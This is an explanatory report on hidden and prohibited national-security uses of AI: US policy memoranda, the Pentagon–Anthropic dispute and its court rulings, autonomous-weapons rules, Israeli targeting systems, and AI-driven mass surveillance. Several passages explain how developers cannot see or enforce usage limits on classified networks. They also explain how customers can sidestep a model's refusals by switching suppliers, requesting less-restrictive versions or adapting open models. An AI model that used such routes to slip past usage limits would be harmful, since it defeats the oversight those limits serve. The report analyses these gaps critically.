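| Record of uses | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, for agency heads and the national security adviser | Reporting rules left to the governance policy |
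| Whistleblowers | Agencies to ensure sufficient protection | No mention |
| Classified annex | Yes | Yes, due within 90 days |
| Suppliers | Agencies to encourage competition | Several suppliers, none able to disable or alter a system without approval |

NSM-25 was less open than its reputation suggests. It too had a classified annex, and its yearly inventories went to officials, not the public. Some of its prohibitions only repeated existing law, such as the ban on unlawfully suppressing speech. But its list of prohibited uses was public, so if a court filing had shown an agency sorting protesters by their political views, anyone could have compared the practice with the list.

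The classified annex to NSPM-11 and the new governance policy were both due by September 3, 2026. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have published the policy or announced that either document is finished. The annex could exist without any announcement, but the absence of a published policy is more significant because its predecessor was public.

One possible reason for delay is that the job of writing the policy went partly to the Committee on National Security Systems, which the president was reorganizing at the time. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-12, a companion memorandum, this committee sets baseline security requirements for computer systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. NSPM-11 also called for a security strategy and testing methods by early October. Officials were to review these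 "prior to publication," with the qualifier "where appropriate" for the testing methods, so the administration evidently meant to publish some of the new rules.

### The arguments over the change

The administration's main argument is speed. NSPM-11 calls for making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay," and its opening section blames earlier bureaucracy for slowing adoption. The administration also argues for reliable supply. A military that depends on a commercial model needs to know that the company won't switch it off during a war, and several suppliers are safer than one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 accuses the Biden policy of creating dependence on single vendors, which is hard to reconcile with NSM-25's direction to officials to seek a wide range of AI systems and a competitive market.

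The administration also wants commanders and agency heads to answer for how their people use AI. Unlike a list of banned uses, which can go out of date, this responsibility extends to uses that nobody foresaw. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI, largely agrees. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he finds more continuity than change between the two policies and regards human accountability as the right basis for military AI. He doubts whether this White House will respect the checks that such a system needs.

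The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing replaces the old framework, so agencies have little guidance on how to protect rights in practice. EPIC also points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens," although constitutional and privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. A memorandum can't cancel those protections, but an analyst who followed its wording might take less care with a permanent resident's data.

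NSPM-11's bar on unlawful surveillance forbids only what some other rule already forbids. Some mass surveillance, the collection or analysis of data on large populations without individual suspicion, is lawful in the United States. Judges decide the limits of Section 702 in secret opinions, such as the one that Wyden could not describe. An outsider would need to read unreleased government documents to know which AI surveillance the memorandum prohibits. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in the article with Horowitz that the memorandum also does not settle whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. He wants Congress to write the ban into law.

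I think EPIC's objection is the stronger one for this subject. Commanders are accountable to their superiors, and the public learns of a failure only if someone near the top chooses to disclose it.

Congress has started work on legislation, which would at least outlast a change of president. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, require autonomous systems to keep records of how they select targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

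### What suppliers can see on a classified network

When a company uses a model over the internet, its requests pass through servers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. Depending on the contract, the developer can scan those requests for misuse, suspend the account and replace the model with a safer version.

A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet. Staff with clearances install a copy of the model inside it, and the requests and answers stay there. Many of those requests are secret, so the developer's safety team can't read them. A few of the developer's engineers may have clearances and help to run the system, but they see only what their task requires, and telling a manager without clearance what they saw would be a crime. The developer may know how much computing power the customer has paid for, but little about what the customer does with it.

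When a model runs on an isolated network, a contract that bans a use depends mostly on the customer's word. The model's training is a partial safeguard, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will still tend to refuse them there. But the customer can ask for a version that refuses less. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material.

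In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," in a memo quoted in Common Cause's *Congressional Oversight Letter re DOD AI* (2026), and its dispute with Anthropic followed. NSPM-11 went further, directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, degrade it or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause probably matters more for systems in a connected cloud, because a developer has no remote control over a system on an isolated network. Even so, a developer that found a dangerous flaw after delivery would need the government's permission to fix it. Lawyers could also argue over whether a trained refusal counts as a way to "prevent use."

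As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, and they report these exceptions to two White House advisers, not to the public.

The White House announced that eight AI companies had agreed in May 2026 to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. If one company's model refuses an agency's request, the agency can try another's, and the first company may never find out. The memorandum also allows agencies to adapt open-source models, which anyone can download, so a developer may not know that the military is using its model.

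### Whistleblowers with a clearance

If suppliers can't see a prohibited use, the people working on it are the most likely to report it. In the United States, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives them a narrow way to do so. An employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees, and the complaint stays secret throughout.

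Officials can delay a complaint before it reaches Congress. In 2019 an inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department and at first withheld it from Congress. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent.

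The 1998 law did not forbid retaliation. President Obama forbade it in a 2012 directive, and Congress wrote similar protection into law in 2014, including a ban on revoking someone's clearance as punishment. Losing a clearance usually means losing the job. Intelligence employees seek remedies through inspectors general and agency heads, and generally can't take their case to an ordinary court. A separate statute lets employees of defense contractors sue, but it does not cover disclosures about the intelligence agencies.

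US whistleblower laws do not protect someone who gives classified information to a newspaper. The Espionage Act of 1917 has no public-interest defense, and judges have not let defendants argue one. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers leaves the protection of classified information to national law.

The definition of an urgent concern includes serious abuses and violations of law, but it excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters." The channel that protects an analyst who discovers illegal wiretapping probably doesn't protect an engineer who helps build a lawful weapon that chooses its own human targets and who believes that no army should have one. California's protection for frontier developers' employees is unlikely to help the engineer, because it depends on the same definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out lawful federal activity.

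## Defense programs: autonomous weapons, targeting and nuclear command

The engineer's weapon in that example would be lawful because the United States does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, stresses this because news reports often get it wrong. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has or is developing such weapons, but they have said it may have to develop them if its competitors do.

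Software that proposes large numbers of human targets is the most likely hidden use of AI in classified defense programs. Israeli intelligence officers have described one such system in detail, and the American military openly uses related tools. The argument that these programs hide weapons that attack without a human decision rests mostly on motive and on a policy that does not rule them out. There is almost no evidence that any state intends to let AI launch nuclear weapons.

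### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon needs no operator to pick its targets, though it may have a supervisor who can call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a tank its operator chose, attacks only targets that a person has picked.

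The design of all these weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. This is a looser requirement than human control, and according to a 2018 government white paper, no single level of judgment is appropriate in every situation. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones over a valley for two hours with orders to destroy any rocket launcher they recognize, and nobody approves the individual strikes. The commander could still comply by choosing the valley, the hours and the type of target, provided he or she understood how the drones behave and had good reason to think the attack legal.

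The directive is stricter about testing. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and they must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask the operator for instructions. If machine learning or anything else changes how a weapon operates, its developers must test it again.

A fully autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three of the Defense Department's most senior officials, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need."

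The directive has wide exemptions. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do most supervised systems that defend ships and bases, such as the Phalanx gun, which American warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles.

In 2019 a Pentagon official said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, or perhaps program managers had kept an operator in each decision partly to avoid the paperwork. The remark predates the full-scale war in Ukraine, where jamming has made drones that can operate without a radio link far more attractive.

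The difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may also be a software setting. The directive would call for new tests and a review before anyone changed the setting, but an outsider couldn't tell from a photograph which mode the drone was in. An army could therefore build and display a semi-autonomous drone openly and keep only its autonomous mode secret.

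Congress has asked for more information than the public gets. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any waiver and, within 30 days, of any change to the directive. Another law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If a weapon has passed the senior review since 2019, it would probably appear in that report, which may not be public.

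The Pentagon was due to update the directive in September 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a new version, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the directive changed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

The Senate committee's draft defense bill would write much of the existing review into law and require that operators be able to step in and stop a weapon. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the testing office that would check whether the weapons work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The Pentagon's general interest in such weapons is public, since it is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command with near-term deadlines (Vincent 2026,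 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic sought a contractual ban that the directive doesn't contain. American defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. The terms for military users, which were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

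The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, mostly from undisputed facts. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules.

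Pentagon officials argued that the military, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law, and that a commander can't depend on a product whose maker might object during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had expected the department to call in real time whenever it needed an exception. The Pentagon also considered the two limits unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

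On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk to national security, which would shut it out of military work, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

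Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected the same two principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Amodei was a competitor writing on the day Anthropic lost its largest government customer. Readers would need to see the contract to settle the dispute. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With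 the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of military AI contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the defense code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
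| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling | Blocked the government's measures, March 26 | Declined to block the designation, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might have a back door into its deployed models, but it backed away from this claim and cited a lack of trust instead. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, even though the government was treating Anthropic as a suspected saboteur. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

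The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever, so the company could in effect deny the Pentagon some function. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives were noble but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

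Both rulings can stand, because the appeals judges said they did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic therefore defeated the wider ban but remains outside the Pentagon's supply chain. On October 13 it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned three similar rulings since 2018, as described in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

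The Pentagon began moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The military's main AI platform, Maven, had switched months earlier. Michael said that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

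### What the dispute revealed about intended uses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made public that the company had agreed to let the military use its model for offensive hacking. It also revealed that the military had used Claude in at least one sensitive operation abroad, and that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about it. Press reports that Anthropic filed in court linked the executive's question to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Claude's role in the operation is not public.

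The court documents describe no plan to use Claude for autonomous killing or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon could change its plans, and its statement covers only Claude.

The argument that Anthropic's limits were redundant is weak, because they would have ruled out some lawful uses. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after a review, and some bulk surveillance is lawful too. If the law had already banned everything Anthropic wanted to ban, "all lawful uses" and Anthropic's wording would have permitted the same things, and either side could have given way without any practical effect.

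The Pentagon's fight against vendors' limits is weak evidence that it has a secret program, because a department that only wanted to keep the option, or disliked vendors' vetoes on principle, would have fought too. Suppose an observer had put the chance of such a program at 30 percent before the dispute. If the Pentagon was 90 percent likely to fight the limits with a program and 70 percent likely without one, the observer should raise the estimate to about 36 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would change the estimate only a little.

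Anthropic could not have found out how the military was using its model. Claude Gov scores each request for risk, but the company can't see the scores, and the scoring can't block a request. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the two limits as purely contractual. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised similar concerns. If that is accurate, no other supplier had started a dispute of this kind, so the lack of complaints from them isn't evidence of how the military uses their models.

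### Targets by the thousand

Software that nominates targets leaves the attack to people, so Directive 3000.09 does not treat it as an autonomous weapon. Where the software is separate from any weapon, the directive doesn't apply to it at all. The best-known examples of target-nominating software are Israeli.

The Israeli army has never hidden the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said the system produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with the roughly 50 a year that analysts had previously produced. The army's website praised the system's speed in November 2023, a few weeks into the next war.

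Lavender, an Israeli army system that identifies suspected militants, became public in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. It was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the army trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender then looked for similar traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise someone's score. The number of suspects depended on where commanders set the cutoff, and it peaked at 37,000.

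About two weeks into the war, the officers said, a manual check of several hundred names found the system right in roughly 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved its wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program alerted the army when a man marked as a target entered his family home, and the army often bombed him there. The officers said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths when targeting a junior militant.

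If those figures are right, a list of 37,000 names with a 10 percent error rate would contain about 3,700 wrongly marked people. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days. Not everyone on the list was attacked, and the 90 percent accuracy figure came from the army's own sample, which no outsider has seen.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

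Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the six officers. In February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gave a public lecture at Tel Aviv University about using machine learning to find members of armed groups. In 2021 the unit's commander had published a book under a pen name calling for a machine that could generate thousands of targets in wartime. The lecture and the book are hard to reconcile with a complete denial that such software exists. The New York Times later reported, from its own interviews, that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The 20-second checks and the 37,000 names still rest on anonymous testimony, although several officers gave broadly consistent accounts.

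The software's existence therefore seems well supported, but the account of how the army used it remains a serious allegation. The customary law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a glance at a name would be hard to defend as verification. No treaty bans the software, and any breach would lie in the officers' conduct and their orders.

The Israeli army also had good reason to keep Lavender's workings secret, whether or not it broke the law. A militant who knew that changing phones raised his score could keep the same phone. L in the inequality set out earlier is therefore large, which is also why the classified targeting tool was worth hiding.

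American forces use comparable tools and have made at least the outlines public. The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and track targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked each recommendation. A Georgetown University study that year found that a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven could rival the output of a team of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

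A public description like this omits details an outsider would need to judge the system, such as its error rate, how long an analyst spends on each suggestion, and whether Maven scores individual people. By giving analysts less time to check each suggestion, a classified program could go from assisting them to replacing them without any new technology.

### Nuclear command

Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in charge of launch:

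- The United States said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- China made its pledge jointly with the United States, in the 2024 statement mentioned earlier.

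Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made a comparable explicit pledge. A later government could drop any of the existing pledges. In the United States, NSPM-11 has already rescinded the policy that barred agencies from taking humans out of nuclear decisions. Congress declared in the defense act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but a declaration of policy is weaker than a ban.

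The statement with China covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French commitment also covers actions critical to *informing* that decision, which could include early warning. The difference matters for hidden programs because a state could keep the narrower promise while using an AI system to warn its leader of incoming missiles and recommend a response.

False alarms are an old risk in early warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. A person who had learned to trust an AI system because it was nearly always right might find it harder to reject a false alarm, especially with only minutes to decide.

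The Senate's draft defense bill leaves a similar gap, because its ban on AI launch decisions does not cover choosing nuclear targets. According to the Arms Control Association, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting in a separate bill in June 2026.

Governments have little reason to hide an automatic launch system, because a secret one deters nobody. The Soviet Union hid Perimetr for a time, but former Soviet officers say it still left the final step to a crew in a bunker. Secrecy makes more sense for AI that finds an enemy's submarines or mobile missiles, because an enemy that knew about it would move or disguise them. Such a tool would not break the pledges, but it could frighten a rival into launching early if the rival suspected it existed.

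### Secret does not mean advanced

Private companies spend most of the money on AI and sell to everyone, so secret military AI is not necessarily years ahead of what the public can buy. Stealth aircraft were years ahead because only governments wanted them and only government money could develop them.

Some government tools lag behind commercial ones. In September 2026 an American official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home as in four hours on government systems. The official couldn't build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. Another official liked the platform enough to refuse any work that staff hadn't run through AI at least once. Both spoke anonymously about an unclassified platform for office work, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about secret networks.

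Still, there are reasons to expect delays on classified networks too. To improve a model there, the developer has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it. A better model may appear every month or two, so even a short approval process leaves soldiers with an older one. For its classified work, the Pentagon also lost one of the strongest developers when it quarreled with Anthropic.

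The government sometimes gets a model before the public does. News outlets reported in April 2026 that the National Security Agency had started using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking skill. At the time, the Pentagon was fighting to keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. But Anthropic had announced the model and briefed officials on it, so the agency had early access to a known product.

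The lag is little reassurance about prohibited uses. Lavender, as the officers described it, did not need a frontier model. It scored people by their resemblance to known militants, a standard machine-learning technique that companies have long used to find likely customers or fraudsters. Its power came from the surveillance data behind it and the army's willingness to act on the results. A classified program with mediocre software, exceptional data and loose rules could do more harm than one with the best model on the market.

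### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Under the order, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs Maven and GenAI.mil, became the Super Intelligence Office, though the new name did not mark any technical advance.

The office then redesigned its website. Earlier versions had named other officials and their jobs, but by late November the leadership page listed only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing Maven. An anonymous source said that Colonel Molly Solsbury, whose appointment to the job was reported in August, no longer held it,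 and that several other senior posts were empty.

Vacancies and a reorganization could explain most of this, and the office says its existing programs will continue without interruption. Removing a name makes it harder for a reporter, a congressional aide or a worried contractor to find out who is responsible for the software that helps choose American targets, but it doesn't hide any algorithm from an enemy. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied."

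## Intelligence agencies: mass surveillance and hacking

Surveillance is harder to notice than the bombing in Gaza, where people could see which houses Israel hit even though the software that helped choose them was secret. Someone whose calls an intelligence agency has recorded usually never finds out.

Mass surveillance is the prohibited use of AI that intelligence agencies are most likely to be hiding, and Israel's Unit 8200 is the best-documented example. The next most likely is hacking with models that find software flaws. Reporters have learned that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has such a model, but they know little about how the agency uses it. Few laws completely forbid spy agencies from doing either, so the relevant bans are mostly in contracts and proposals.

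### Why lawful spying stays secret

During the Second World War, Britain read German military messages encrypted with the Enigma machine. This broke no law, but the British government kept it secret until 1974, probably in part because other countries still used similar machines.

Agencies describe this secrecy as protecting sources and methods. A source may be a phone company that hands over records, and a method may be software that can follow a conversation in a rare dialect. An agency would lose the use of either if suspects learned of it, whether or not the surveillance was lawful.

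Surveillance is harder to detect than most military activity. A nuclear test shakes the ground, satellites can photograph a missile launch, and a battle leaves wreckage, but surveillance only copies data, so an intercepted call still goes through. If the surveillance leads to an arrest, the police can often give another reason for it. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration had told agents to hide tips that came from intercepts and to reconstruct their investigations from other evidence.

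### From a phone call to a file

Suppose that a taxi driver calls his cousin to complain about a new checkpoint, in a country whose intelligence agency runs AI on the whole phone network. The agency would handle the call in five steps:

1. Collection or purchase. The agency records the call at the phone company. Agencies also buy data from brokers. In January 2024 Senator Wyden published letters in which the NSA confirmed that it buys records of Americans' internet traffic.
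2. Linking. Software matches the phone number to the driver's name, address, license plate and photographs, so that one file holds everything the agency has on him.
3. Transcription and translation. Speech recognition turns the call into text, and a language model translates it and sums it up in a line.
4. Ranking. Software scores the driver against everyone else, perhaps by his words, his contacts and his movements.
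5. Human review. An analyst looks at the people with the highest scores and decides whether to read more, request an arrest or do nothing.

Language models make it cheap to process the data that agencies collect. *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'* (Bellaby, 2024) describes AI as a solution to a bottleneck, since agencies have long collected more than they could process. The Israeli army's data on Microsoft's servers, for instance, was equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. An analyst listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear it all. At an assumed price of 10 cents per hour of audio, software could transcribe it for $20 million.

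Agencies had speech recognition and keyword searches before they had language models, but a keyword search misses people who avoid the keyword. With a language model, an analyst can search for everyone who has sounded angrier about the government since the spring.

Ranking is less dependable. Suppose 500 people in a population of 5 million are planning attacks, and the software flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everybody else. It would flag 450 of the planners and about 50,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be planning attacks. Analysts would have to clear the rest, which they could not do properly at 20 seconds a name, the pace one officer described for Lavender.

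### When a search becomes mass surveillance

People often disagree about which of the five steps counts as mass surveillance. The table applies three definitions to the same phone network.

| What the agency does | Collecting everyone's data is enough | Software must analyze everyone's data | People must read large numbers of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records one suspect's calls under a warrant | No | No | No |
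| Stores every call in a city and looks up one suspect's number | Yes | No | No |
| Has a model score every caller, and analysts read the top 100 files | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row describes surveillance that language models make affordable. An agency that used the narrowest definition could have software analyze every call in the country and truthfully deny, by that definition, that it conducted mass surveillance. Definitions like this have been official policy. Under Pentagon rules issued in 1982 and replaced in 2016, an agency had "collected" electronic data only once it had processed the data into intelligible form.

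In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that interference with privacy begins when an agency intercepts messages in bulk and grows more serious with each later step. The court allowed bulk interception but required independent authorization and supervision throughout. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), who studied British security agencies and police, likewise treat automated analysis as a source of intrusion.

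### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

Unit 8200 used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, about as many as its own servers could hold. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organizations then built a separate area for the unit on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where it began storing the calls of millions of people. These details come from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an August 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian that drew on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents.

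Several Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour." If the unit did this day and night, it would record more than four calls a day for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, which is probably close to all their calls.

The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. The figure of 200 million hours was converted from this volume and is not a count of recordings. The conversion uses about 57 megabytes per hour, roughly twice what standard phone audio needs, so the same space could hold more calls. But dozens of other Israeli units also bought storage from Microsoft, and the documents don't show how much of the data was Unit 8200's.

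Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, reported that Israeli officers could replay the calls of ordinary civilians from an archive. Three intelligence sources said that the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. A separate system rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed.

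The unit was also developing its own language model. It had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations, according to a source in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the words came from people not suspected of a crime and could later help cast suspicion on others. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees on the project during their reserve duty, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense, according to Arab News' *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation*.

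Israeli officials also had a legal reason to keep quiet about the cloud project. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on corporate supply chains could lead to court orders restricting services to Israel if the companies' role became known. The Justice and Finance ministries worried that lawsuits abroad could force a cloud company to hand over the data.

### Two reviews of the same customer

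In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) said its first review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defense ministry had broken the company's terms of service. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees for the review, but said it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

After the August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the services used by a unit within the ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access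 without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft's contract terms bar the mass surveillance of civilians, but the company has not explicitly confirmed a breach. Its investigators worked from financial statements, emails and other business records and never opened the stored files, so they established that the storage existed but not what it contained. An Associated Press story carried by The New Arab went further, reporting that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (2026), kept to the narrower finding. The Decoder noted that the report also left out staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

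Even the narrow finding is hard to reconcile with the Israeli army's statement, issued after the investigation appeared, that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. The evidence that the army kept a vast archive on Azure is therefore strong. The evidence that the archive contained the calls of millions of civilians is good, but it comes from army insiders and leaked documents.

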